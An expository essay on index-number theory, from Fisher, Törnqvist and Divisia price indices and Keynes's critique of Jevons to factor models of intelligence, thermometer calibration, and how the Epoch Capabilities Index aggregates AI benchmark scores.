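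The same family of preferences includes both composite-commodity cases, and Fisher's index gives the right answer in each. At one extreme, the goods are perfect substitutes, so a household that buys some of each in both years must have faced unchanged relative prices. At the other, the household never substitutes one good for another, so its purchases change in proportion.

The Törnqvist index is exact for another flexible form, the translog, in which the logarithm of cost is a quadratic function of the logarithms of prices and of the standard of living. Diewert showed, without assuming homothetic preferences, that the Törnqvist price index then equals the Konüs index for the geometric mean of the two years' standards of living. In the example, the index rises by 5.9%. Correa Moylan Walsh, whose search for an absolute measure Keynes had criticized, also devised a formula that was later found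 to be superlative. It values a loaf at two lamps, the geometric mean of one and four, and gives a rise of 13.3%.

Diewert explains that the superlative indices agree because they have the same slopes and curvature when two periods are nearly alike, whereas Laspeyres and Paasche share only the slopes. Differences between the superlative indices are therefore usually tiny in annual data, though they can be larger in comparisons between countries or between months. There are infinitely many superlative indices. Fisher's belongs to a family with a parameter *r* and has *r* = 2, while the member with *r* = 10 gives a rise of 16.5% for the bread-and-lamp economy. Diewert recommends small values of *r*, because for large ones the preferences behind the formula make sense only over a narrow range of baskets. He also warns that statisticians generally do not know where the range ends, even for the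 usual formulas. Under the preferences fitted above, a household with more than about nine lamps per loaf would be worse off with one more lamp.

The agreement also depends heavily on smoothness, as two imaginary households show. Both have homothetic preferences and value a loaf at either one lamp or four. Household A values it at four whenever it has fewer loaves than lamps, and household B only when it has more than 20 lamps for every 7 loaves. In both years, neither could have afforded anything it liked better than the recorded purchases. Starting from 7 loaves and 20 lamps, A would swap 10.4 lamps for 2.6 loaves and be just as well off with 9.6 of each, so its real consumption has fallen by 4%. B would swap 6.5 lamps for 6.5 loaves and be just as well off with 13.5 of each, so its real consumption has risen by 35%.

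The data show the rate of exchange at two points but not where it changed between them. Fisher's and Törnqvist's formulas both spread the change smoothly over the interval, which is why they agree. Their agreement is good evidence that the choice among ordinary smooth curves hardly matters, but it is no evidence that tastes are smooth. Gradual change is probably a fair assumption for millions of households together, since they are unlikely to all switch at the same point. The assumption also matters less when the two periods are close together, because the Laspeyres and Paasche limits are then usually close too.

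### An index made for calculus

Before Keynes called total output unsuitable for the differential calculus, the French economist François Divisia had already proposed an index that is defined by calculus, and *The Early History of Price Index Research* (1988) counts it among five early approaches to the problem. At every instant, the growth rate of total quantity Q is the average of the growth rates of the separate quantities, weighted by each good's current share of spending, sᵢ:

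d ln Q/dt = Σ sᵢ × d ln qᵢ/dt

The price index P has the same form, with prices in place of quantities. The growth rates of the two indices add up exactly to the growth rate of spending. The shares do not change over an instant, so the old and new weights are the same. Integrating the growth rates gives the change over a year or a decade. The chained indices that statistical agencies publish approximate this in steps of a month, a quarter or a year.

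The integration can give a different index value even when prices and purchases return to where they started. Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on bread when poor and 15% when rich. While it is poor, the price of bread doubles, and the Divisia price index rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. The household then becomes rich, with prices unchanged. Bread returns to its old price, and the index falls by a factor of only 2^0.15, or about 1.11. Finally the household becomes poor again. It now faces the same prices and buys the same goods as at the start, but the price index is 37% higher and the matching quantity index is 27% lower.

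*Divisia index numbers* (Hulten, 1973) examined when a Divisia index does not depend on the path that prices and quantities take. A walker on a hill who adds up every climb and descent gets the difference in height between start and finish, whichever path he took, because every point on the hill has a height. Similarly, the Divisia index is independent of the path only if prices and quantities have a counterpart to height, which is a function whose slopes are the budget shares. For a price index, this requires the shares to depend on prices alone and not on the standard of living, so preferences must again be homothetic. Divisia's method therefore cannot create a quantity where none exists, but it does make Keynes's objection testable, since budget shares are observable.

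Oulton reports that studies of demand decisively reject homothetic preferences. Engel's law, one of the oldest findings in the field, is that food takes a smaller share of the budget as income rises. In Britain, food's share fell from 25% in 1975 to 15% in 1999. Oulton measured how much this matters for an index, using 70 products that made up nearly all of the Retail Prices Index from 1974 to 2004. He estimated how each product's budget share responds to real income, and used the estimates to work out what the shares would have been if the standard of living had stayed at its level in a chosen year. With these shares as weights, he could calculate a Konüs index for the standard of living in each of the 31 years.

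The chained Fisher and Törnqvist indices both rose by 6.15% a year. The Konüs indices rose by between 5.91% a year, for the 2004 standard of living, and 6.39%, for the 1978 standard. Over thirty years, a gap of half a percentage point a year makes a difference of about 15% in the price level, and so in real income. The spread was slightly wider (2.34% to 2.97% a year) in the calmer period after 1990. The agreement between the two formulas was therefore a poor guide to how much measured inflation depended on the standard of living. However, the 31 Konüs indices averaged 6.20% a year, so the usual formulas were close to the middle of the range.

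In the same data, Oulton found that the Paasche price index rose faster than the Laspeyres index over these thirty years. This could not have happened if a single household with constant homothetic preferences had made Britain's purchases. His own estimates are also somewhat uncertain, because real income and relative prices moved so closely together that their effects on spending are hard to separate.

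### New goods, changed tastes and different households

So far both years have had the same list of goods, but Diewert suggests that perhaps one or two per cent of consumer products appear or disappear every month. The easy method is to compare only the products on sale in both periods, which Keynes in 1930 called the "highest common factor" method. This leaves out whatever people gain from a new product. In 1940 Hicks proposed making the ordinary formulas work again by giving the new product a reservation price for the period before it existed, a price just high enough that nobody would buy any.

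Suppose radios arrive in year 1 and take 10% of spending, and their reservation price in year 0 was *m* times their year-1 price, adjusted for general inflation. In the Törnqvist case, the matched-products index understates the growth of real consumption by a factor of *m* raised to half the new good's share, here m^0.05. If *m* is 2, the true figure is 3.5% higher than the published figure. If *m* is 10, it is 12% higher. Economists can try to estimate *m* from how demand responds to prices, but by definition nobody paid the reservation price. Products that disappear cause an error in the opposite direction.

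Better versions of old goods raise the same difficulty, and lighting is the classic case. The economist William Nordhaus studied the history of the price of light, rather than that of lamps or fuel. Hulten quotes his conclusion that official data "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history". In 1996, an American advisory commission estimated that the consumer price index rose 0.6 percentage points a year too fast because it missed improvements in quality. Over thirty years, an error of that size would overstate the price level by about a fifth. Superlative formulas could still agree to two decimals, since they would all use the same faulty prices.

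A price index can be exact even when tastes change. Diewert calculates how much the cost of the old standard of living rose for someone with the old tastes, and how much the cost of the new standard rose for someone with the new tastes. He then takes the geometric mean of the two. If both sets of tastes have the translog form, and budget shares respond to price changes in the same way before and after, this mean is exactly the Törnqvist price index, no matter how far tastes have shifted from bread to lamps.

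The quantity index loses more of its meaning. Dividing the 20% rise in spending by the 5.9% rise in prices (1.20/1.059) still gives a 13.3% rise in quantity, but 1.133 is no longer the number of old baskets that one household finds as good as the new one. If people had household A's tastes in year 0 and household B's in year 1, the new basket is worse than the old by the earlier tastes and better by the later ones. Index theory has no neutral tastes for deciding between these two rankings. Keynes's comparison of Pharaoh's slaves with Fifth Avenue's motor cars seems to be a case of this kind.

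Finally, a country contains many households, and their costs can rise at different rates. Suppose that two households made the year-0 purchases. The poorer spent £4, of which £3.20 went on bread, and the richer spent £16, of which £6.80 went on bread. Bread then doubled in price and lamps halved. The cost of the old basket rose by 70% for the poorer household and by 14% for the richer. Together their baskets went from £20 to £25, the same 25% rise as before, but the plain average of the two households' increases is 42%. In 1959 S. J. Prais named the first kind of average, which weights households by their spending, "plutocratic" and the second, which weights them equally, "democratic". The two would be equal if both households had the same homothetic tastes, since each would then spend the same share on bread.

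Diewert shows that the theory of bounds still holds without that assumption. One can define an index for the total cost of keeping every household at its own standard of living, and the Laspeyres and Paasche indices bound it much as they do for one household. But this index weights each household by its spending, so the richer household here has four times the weight of the poorer.

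## The statistical case for one hidden quantity behind many measurements

Index theorists defend an aggregate by describing a household for which different baskets are worth definite amounts. An older defence treats the measurements as imperfect readings of one quantity. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature five times and averages the readings is estimating one temperature from five readings, each with a small error. If price changes or test scores are readings in this sense, an index can measure a single thing without a common unit for loaves and lamps. Statisticians call a quantity that they infer from a pattern of measurements a latent variable.

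### Price changes as readings of the value of gold

In the 1860s the English economist W. Stanley Jevons wanted to know how far the gold discoveries in California and Australia had lowered the value of gold, and so of money. He reasoned that more gold should raise all prices in the same proportion, while harvests and inventions push individual prices up or down. Averaging many prices would largely cancel these separate disturbances, and, he wrote, "the one required variation of gold will remain undiminished" (quoted in Diewert 2020, *Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory*).

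F. Y. Edgeworth, who developed the idea, compared it to telling the time by shadows, and Keynes quotes the comparison in volume 1 of his *Treatise on Money* (1930). The aim is to measure how much shadows have lengthened as the day advances, but the trees are swaying, so a single shadow may mislead and it is better to average several. The width of the trees is irrelevant, and a spreading beech is as useful as a thin pine. The method therefore needs no weights, and the price of pepper is as good a reading as the price of bread, however little people spend on pepper.

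For each good *n*, the model is

ln(p₁ₙ / p₀ₙ) = π + εₙ

where π is the logarithm of the change common to all prices and εₙ is a disturbance peculiar to that good. The disturbances average zero, have the same spread and are independent of one another. Write xₙ for the left-hand side. The method of least squares picks the π that makes Σ(xₙ − π)² as small as possible. The slope of this sum with respect to π is −2Σ(xₙ − π), which is zero when π is the plain average of the xₙ. Converting back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the price ratios.

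If the disturbances are instead added to the price ratios, the same steps lead to the arithmetic mean. Edgeworth thought it more plausible that they are added to the logarithms. A price can multiply without limit but cannot fall below zero, so the distribution of the ratios should be skewed, while that of their logarithms could be symmetric.

In the bread-and-lamp economy, bread doubled in price and lamps halved. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so on Jevons's method the value of money did not change. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, a 25% rise. Going backwards from year 1 to year 0, bread halves and lamps double, yet the arithmetic mean again shows a 25% rise. The geometric mean avoids this absurdity because it is 1 in both directions.

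The model also provides a standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, which is the spread of the xₙ divided by the square root of the number of goods. With only bread and lamps it is 0.69 in logarithms, or a factor of two in either direction. With a hundred goods, of which half doubled and half halved, it would be 0.07, or about 7%. It shrinks in this way only if the disturbances are independent. Jevons worked out a margin of error in 1869, and *On the Stochastic Approach to Index Numbers* (Diewert, 2010) describes that work as the first fairly complete account of this approach.

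### "There is no bull's-eye"

Keynes set out the model in his prize essay of 1909. *Should Exact Index Numbers Have Standard Errors?* (Feenstra and Reinsdorf, 2003) points out that the essay described the uniform change coming from the side of money as "the object of our investigations". By 1930 Keynes thought the whole conception was "root-and-branch erroneous". He argued that prices were not like shots scattered around a target, because "there is no bull's-eye", and that Jevons "was pursuing a mirage".

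He first argued that prices do not move independently. When one price moves, people have more or less left to spend on everything else, so other prices must move too. Suppose households have £20 to spend, and there are 10 loaves and 10 lamps at £1 each. The harvest fails, and 8 loaves sell at £1.50. That takes £12 and leaves £8 for the 10 lamps, which now sell for 80p. The quantity of money hasn't changed, but the geometric mean of the two price ratios is √(1.5 × 0.8) ≈ 1.095, a rise of 9.5%.

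Now suppose the scarce good is pepper, and households spend only £1 of their £20 on it and the other £19 on 19 lamps. If 10 ounces of pepper at 10p become 8 ounces at 15p, households spend £1.20 on pepper. That leaves £18.80 for the lamps, so the price of a lamp falls from £1 to about 99p. The geometric mean of the two prices rises by 22%. The price of the scarce good rose by half in both cases, but the price of lamps fell by 20% in the first and by 1% in the second. A statistician who wants to know how the disturbances are related must therefore know how much people spend on each good, so the method needs the weights it was supposed to avoid.

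More data would not help with this. Jevons's method also requires a general price level that does not change when only relative prices do. Keynes's second, more fundamental objection was that the price level "is itself a function of relative prices". After the bad harvest, the original basket of 10 loaves and 10 lamps costs £23 instead of £20. Jevons would treat the extra £3 as noise hiding an unchanged value of money, but for anyone asking what money will buy, the £3 is part of the answer. "Unchanged" could be defined to mean that total money transactions stayed the same, or that the stock of money did. Each definition leads to a particular index that Keynes had already catalogued, and he thought there was nothing else to measure.

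Even if gold is a real common cause of price changes, it need not affect all prices equally. Keynes credited Divisia with noticing this about monetary causes. New gold, for instance, reaches miners first and raises the prices of what they buy.

Defenders of the method had found it reassuring that rival price indices agreed fairly well. Keynes pointed out that these indices all covered wholesale prices and, as Diewert recounts, showed that consumer prices could move quite differently. Indices that draw on similar goods tend to agree whether or not they measure anything more general.

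### Inflation with a margin of error

Economists revived the approach around 1980, mainly to get a margin of error for inflation estimates. The Australian economists Kenneth Clements and H. Y. Izan restored the weights by assuming that the disturbance for each good has variance σ²/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the good's share of spending, so goods with larger shares have steadier prices. Least squares then gives a weighted average, π = Σwᵢxᵢ. If wᵢ is the average of the two years' shares, this is the Törnqvist price index, which superlative index theory also supports.

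For the bread-and-lamp economy, the estimate is again a 5.9% rise in prices, but the standard error is still 0.69, so the range within one standard error runs from a fall of almost half to more than a doubling. The Fisher and Törnqvist figures for the same economy differ by only half a percentage point. Both margins are correct because they measure different things. The half-point is the effect of choosing between two formulas for one household. The standard error is so large because two goods whose prices moved in opposite directions provide almost no information about a common trend, if there is one.

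The Törnqvist formula does not require a common trend, either. The econometrician Henri Theil derived it in 1967 by imagining that someone draws a pound of spending at random, with an equal chance of taking it from either year. The person then notes how the price of the item it bought changed between the two years. The average of these price changes, measured in logarithms, gives the Törnqvist index. Any set of price changes has such an average, even if the changes are unrelated.

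In 1987 Clements and Izan answered Keynes by letting relative prices have trends of their own:

ln(pᵢₜ / pᵢ,ₜ₋₁) = πₜ + βᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here πₜ is general inflation in year *t*, and βᵢ is the steady drift of one good's price relative to the rest, as when computers get cheaper every year. Adding 1% to every πₜ and subtracting 1% from every βᵢ would fit the data equally well, so they required the weighted average of the βᵢ to be zero. Feenstra and Reinsdorf observe that the justification for this kind of restriction is purely statistical, in that it allows the calculation to produce an answer.

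Diewert made four criticisms of the revived approach. First, its assumption about variances is false, since food has a large share of spending and energy a small one, and both have volatile prices. Clements and Izan had admitted that the assumption failed in their own data. Second, the approach uses the same weights to describe how noisy each price is and to define the general trend, and there is no reason one set should suit both purposes. Third, adding another year of data changes the estimates for earlier years. Fourth, Keynes's objection still applies, because relative prices do not drift at constant rates. If each βᵢ could vary from year to year, there would be too many unknowns to estimate.

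Diewert also worked out the version that Edgeworth seems to have had in mind, in which each price is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. The steadiest prices then dominate, even if people buy little of those goods. This weighting is sensible for detecting a common movement in prices, but clearly not for measuring the cost of living.

He did agree with his opponents that we know the rate of inflation better if every price rises by 5% than if some prices double and others halve, yet the usual formulas give a single exact figure in either case. He wrote that they "give a false sense of precision", which is close to Keynes's complaint about mock precision. He proposed publishing the spread of results from several good formulas, or the scatter of individual price changes, beside the index. Clements, Izan and Selvanathan (2006) replied to his criticisms in *Stochastic Index Numbers*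 and argued that the whole probability distribution of inflation is more valuable than a single rate.

Feenstra and Reinsdorf take a middle position that seems right. A common trend is often realistic for different sellers of one product, but not for all goods together. For broader indices, they keep the economic formula and treat both prices and tastes, or technology, as partly random. When they applied this method to estimates of productivity growth in Singapore, they could not distinguish growth from zero in any single year, or over any five or ten years, but it was clearly positive over fifteen years. A hidden common movement is therefore most believable among goods that are nearly alike, which are also the goods Keynes objected least to adding together.

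### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an estimate of one quantity

The ECI applies the same idea to AI models. It resembles the item response models used in educational testing, which explain a person's answers by one ability and by the difficulty and slope of each question. Ho and colleagues use scores on whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their equation is

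score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the AI model's capability, which is the same number for every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The slope α is how sharply scores rise around the midpoint. It is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty.

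Take one model and two benchmarks whose difficulties and slopes are already known. The easier has D = 1 and α = 2, and the harder has D = 2 and α = 4. The model scores 80% on the first and 30% on the second. Turning the equation round gives the capability that each score implies:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Easier benchmark: C = 1 + ln(0.8/0.2)/2 = 1 + 1.386/2 ≈ 1.69

Harder benchmark: C = 2 + ln(0.3/0.7)/4 = 2 − 0.847/4 ≈ 1.79

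These are two readings of one quantity, like Jevons's two price changes, and they disagree slightly. Least squares picks the C that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores. Trying different values gives a best C of about 1.78, which predicts scores of 83% and 29%. This is closer to the second reading because the harder benchmark has a steeper curve at that point. A small change in C would change its predicted score much more than the easier benchmark's, so it gets about eight times the weight. The ECI therefore has weights, which depend on how informative a benchmark is at a given level of capability. A benchmark on which a model scores close to 0% or 100% has almost no influence on that model's C.

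In practice nobody knows D and α beforehand either. The program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them all together to reduce the total squared error, with a mild penalty on large values. Apart from that penalty, the scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if every C and D goes up by 5, because the differences C − D don't change, or if every C and D doubles and every α halves. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses its two anchor models instead, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep them at 130 and 150 as new benchmarks arrive. Clements and Izan's restriction on their βᵢ is the same kind of convention.

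The 1,324 scores in the 2025 paper fill only about a fifth of the grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and the fit has to estimate 253 parameters from them. To keep enough overlap, the team left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on a typical benchmark. For those with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. These figures are respectable for so simple a model, but the predictions are for the same scores used to fit it. The errors also have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully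 describe what a model can do, and a second dimension appears in other work on nearly the same data.

By early September 2026, Epoch AI's table covered more than 200 models. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162, well inside that interval, so the order at the top was uncertain. At the bottom, a model from 2023 scored 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

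### Why tests that agree need not have a common cause

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, and psychologists have argued for over a century about what such tests measure. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. He proposed that each result depends on a general factor, *g*, and on something specific to the test:

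xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a child's result on test *j*, eⱼ is the specific part, and λⱼ, the loading, measures how strongly the test is connected with *g*. If all results and *g* are in standard units and the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.30, and the product of these correlations is 0.168. Tests 1 and 3 correlate at 0.48 and tests 2 and 4 at 0.35, which also gives a product of 0.168. Spearman looked for this pattern in his data because a single factor requires it, while tests can all correlate positively without showing it.

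If ten tests have an average correlation of 0.3, arithmetic guarantees that some weighted sum of them accounts for at least 37% of their total variance. The existence of a good summary score is therefore not evidence about what caused the correlations.

Even Spearman's stricter pattern can arise without a general factor, as Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 640 bonds and another uses 490, they will share about 314, and their correlation will be 314/√(640 × 490), or 0.56. If two more tests use 360 and 250 bonds, the correlations among all four tests will match those of Spearman's model with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds enter all four tests, and any two tests correlate because their random selections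 overlap.

Network models explain the correlations without a shared hidden quantity. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In the simplest version, each of two abilities settles at its own limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. If the two limits are independent and vary equally from child to child, the abilities will correlate at about 0.55.

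Correlations from one occasion cannot show which of these explanations is right, but the explanations imply different effects of interventions. If Spearman was right, anything that raised *g* would raise all test scores in proportion to their loadings. In Thomson's model, practice that strengthens a few bonds helps only with the tests that use them. In a network model, improving one ability gradually improves the abilities linked to it.

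Intervention is easier with AI models, because developers train larger and smaller versions by the same recipe. The smallest version of Llama 2 scores 98 on the ECI and the largest scores 114, and Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose with training compute in each of the three Llama families they studied. Training compute is therefore a strong candidate for a real common cause. But a larger model may just pick up more separate skills, as in Thomson's picture. C would then be something like a count of skills, and someone would have to decide what one skill is and whether each counts the same, so the hidden quantity would itself have Keynes's problem of adding unlike things.

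The correlations among benchmarks are also easy to overrate, because the models range from LLaMA-7B to Claude Fable 5 and differ greatly in size and date. Among children aged three to twelve, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds. The correlations would be stronger evidence of a single capability if they held among models of similar size and date.

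### Does Keynes's objection apply to benchmarks?

No published work seems to apply Keynes's criticism of Jevons to AI scores, but the two cases can be compared. One advantage of the ECI is that it assumes less than Jevons did. He assumed that gold moves every price by the same proportion, which Divisia's remark was enough to put in doubt. The ECI's slopes allow benchmarks to respond by different amounts to the same change in capability. It assumes only that the responses follow one dimension, which anyone can check against the errors of the fit.

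The assumption that errors are independent is harder to justify. Keynes's disturbances were linked by a budget, so a rise in one price tended to push others down. A model's benchmark scores can all rise together, although a developer who spends more effort on coding may have less for images. Benchmark errors are usually positively correlated, because developers train on similar data with similar methods, and a technique that improves results on one coding test probably improves them on the next. The shared part of these errors does not cancel in an average. If the errors on 40 benchmarks are equally large and each pair correlates at 0.2, the average is only as accurate as one from 40/(1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5, independent benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks of this kind would never raise that figure above 5. A margin of error that treats the benchmarks as independent would be much too narrow.

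In an extreme case that Ho and colleagues mention, someone arbitrarily splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, and the fit counts it almost twice, although nobody has learned anything new about any model. There is also a parallel to Diewert's point about revision, since the program fits everything together and new results can slightly change the scores of models whose own data have not changed.

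The right weights depend on what the index is for. If capability is one quantity, a benchmark whose scores rise steeply with capability deserves more weight than one whose scores rise slowly, even if its tasks have no practical use. If the index is meant to show how useful a model is, the importance of the tasks matters, just as a cost-of-living index gives bread more weight than pepper because people spend more on it. Epoch AI's index has elements of both. The fit weights benchmarks by how much they reveal about capability, but Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Economic value is a reason to include a benchmark in an index of usefulness, but it doesn't affect how accurately the benchmark measures capability.

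The choice of benchmarks and models can also strengthen the common factor. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so part of the agreement between benchmarks may resemble the agreement among wholesale price indices that did not impress Keynes. They also concentrated on models that had not been heavily tuned for a particular benchmark, and left out the many special set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. That is reasonable for comparing general-purpose models, since a specialist's score on its own test would mislead. But it also removes cases in which a high score on one benchmark goes with low scores on others, so a single dimension fits better than it would for everything developers build.

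## The case for judging an index by what it predicts

Index theorists and statisticians both defend an aggregate by saying what it measures. A pragmatist about measurement will instead accept a number made from unlike things if it predicts something outside itself, or serves some other purpose, with an error that its users know and can tolerate.

Maternity wards use an index like this, the Apgar score. In 1952 the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed giving a newborn baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour) and adding up the points. Heart rate and skin colour have no common unit, and the signs are weighted equally only for convenience. But babies with very low totals are far more likely to die in their first weeks than babies with high ones. Staff can use the total to see quickly which baby needs help, without deciding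 whether a newborn's condition is a single quantity.

On this view, Keynes's complaint becomes a question about forecasting error. In the bread-and-lamp economy, a power company forecasting demand for electricity should weight lamps heavily, and a relief agency forecasting hunger should weight bread heavily. The company's index will rise and the agency's will fall. Both can be right, because the company and the agency check them against different outcomes.

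Judging an index by what it predicts requires a careful test, since almost any series that rises over time will appear to predict any other rising series. A serious test uses an outcome that is not an ingredient of the index and cases that were not used to fit it. It also compares the index with a simpler predictor, such as the date.

### How thermometers were corrected without a true reading

Temperature is now a standard example of an exact quantity, but it began as a set of scales that disagreed. The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, reproduces many of the measurements. Makers marked mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but the three disagree in between. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26.

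Finding out which liquid is right requires knowing how each liquid's volume depends on temperature, and checking that requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike). AI indices have the same problem, since nobody can plot the ECI against true capability.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he assumed would end up exactly halfway between the two. On his scale of 0 to 80 the mixture should have read 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. Mercury was therefore the most accurate of the three, provided that water absorbs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. Other physicists denied that it does. John Dalton's theory of heat implied such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and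 René-Just Haüy's implied they were cooler.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test of thermometers that needed almost no theory. A thing cannot have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of one type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings varied with the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354.0. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, and Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

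Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this kind of agreement as a minimal condition for treating something as measurable. The agreement did not prove that air expands evenly with temperature, and at 320 °C a thermometer containing a different gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, still called the air scale an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though one close enough for practical use.

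Thomson wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and he found one in the theory of heat engines. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but an ideal-gas thermometer would show the same temperatures. Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening and recording how much they cooled. The NYU slides show that the resulting corrections to the air thermometer were at most about 0.4 degrees between 0 and 300 °C.

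The corrections look circular, because the formula for them contains the temperature they are meant to correct. In a version from 1887, by Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, a real gas obeys

pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

Here p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and T is absolute temperature, while p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the melting point of ice. One starts by using the uncorrected air reading as T, calculates φ, corrects the thermometer, and repeats. If the first reading, near the melting point of ice, is wrong by 1%, or 2.7 degrees, φ is wrong by about 3%. But φ is only about a thousandth, so the corrected temperature is wrong by about 0.01 degrees, and another round makes the error negligible.

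Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a system they know is imperfect and use its results to improve it. Chang's example is that he can see the scratches on his glasses only by wearing them. Iteration worked for temperature partly because the errors were small enough to shrink at every round. Researchers could also put several thermometers in the same bath and vary one thing at a time, and the theory of heat eventually defined temperature independently of any thermometer.

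AI indices share some of these advantages. Epoch AI fixes two models at 130 and 150, much as thermometer makers fixed the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, although the three liquids show that two fixed points do not determine the scale between them. Researchers can follow Regnault by building two indices from separate sets of benchmarks and comparing them. But AI research has no counterpart to the theory of heat engines. Developers also train their models with benchmarks in mind, whereas using water to mark thermometers does not change its boiling point.

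Agreement between instruments is also better evidence when they work in different ways. In the late eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as the expansion of air and the time an object took to cool. According to the NYU slides, Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Because the methods were so different, they were unlikely to share the same error. Most AI benchmarks consist of set tasks with marked answers, so they could more easily share an error.

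### What the ECI's method predicts

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, and METR measures it on a separate set of tasks. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both figures, and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85.

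Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Twenty of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted worse than guessing the average, even though its tasks, like most of METR's, are software tasks.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is the exception that stands out, with an R² of 0.97. It had only about ten models in common with METR's data. Five other benchmarks also beat the index, but none of the six had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index had. The index's score must therefore rest on about ten held-out models, and swapping one or two of them could have changed it noticeably. A fairer comparison would test the index and FrontierMath on the same ten models. The index's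 clearest advantage is that it can make predictions for models that were never tested on FrontierMath.

An R² of 0.85 also allows larger errors than readers may expect. If the natural logarithms of the time horizons have a standard deviation of 2, a typical model is a factor of about seven above or below the middle. The typical prediction error is then 2 × √0.15, or 0.77, which is a factor of 2.2. Such an index could distinguish a model that manages twenty-minute tasks from one that manages three-hour tasks, but it could not reliably distinguish a two-hour model from a three-hour one. Since capability scores and time horizons have both risen steadily, a model's release date alone might predict its time horizon fairly well.

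### One capability or many?

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) includes a baseline of that kind, though for a different outcome. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covering the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning or effort setting) with results on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or the use of software tools. In one of them, GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. Zhu asked whether these four benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

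The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks share a pattern that the other benchmarks don't. With each of the twelve benchmarks contributing one unit of variance, the strongest common pattern accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units and the next for 0.91. In a random dataset of the same size, the second pattern would reach 1.57 about one time in twenty, so Zhu's rule keeps only the first. The rule also keeps only one pattern after an adjustment for release date, so by this test there is no separate economic capability.

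The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven, always for models that were not used in the fitting. Release timing and model size alone give an R² of 0.46. The plain average of the other benchmarks gives 0.77, so a single index predicts much better than timing and size do. Summarising the eleven benchmarks by three factors instead of one average raises the R² to 0.81. The squared error falls by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test a single average does leave out some information that helps prediction.

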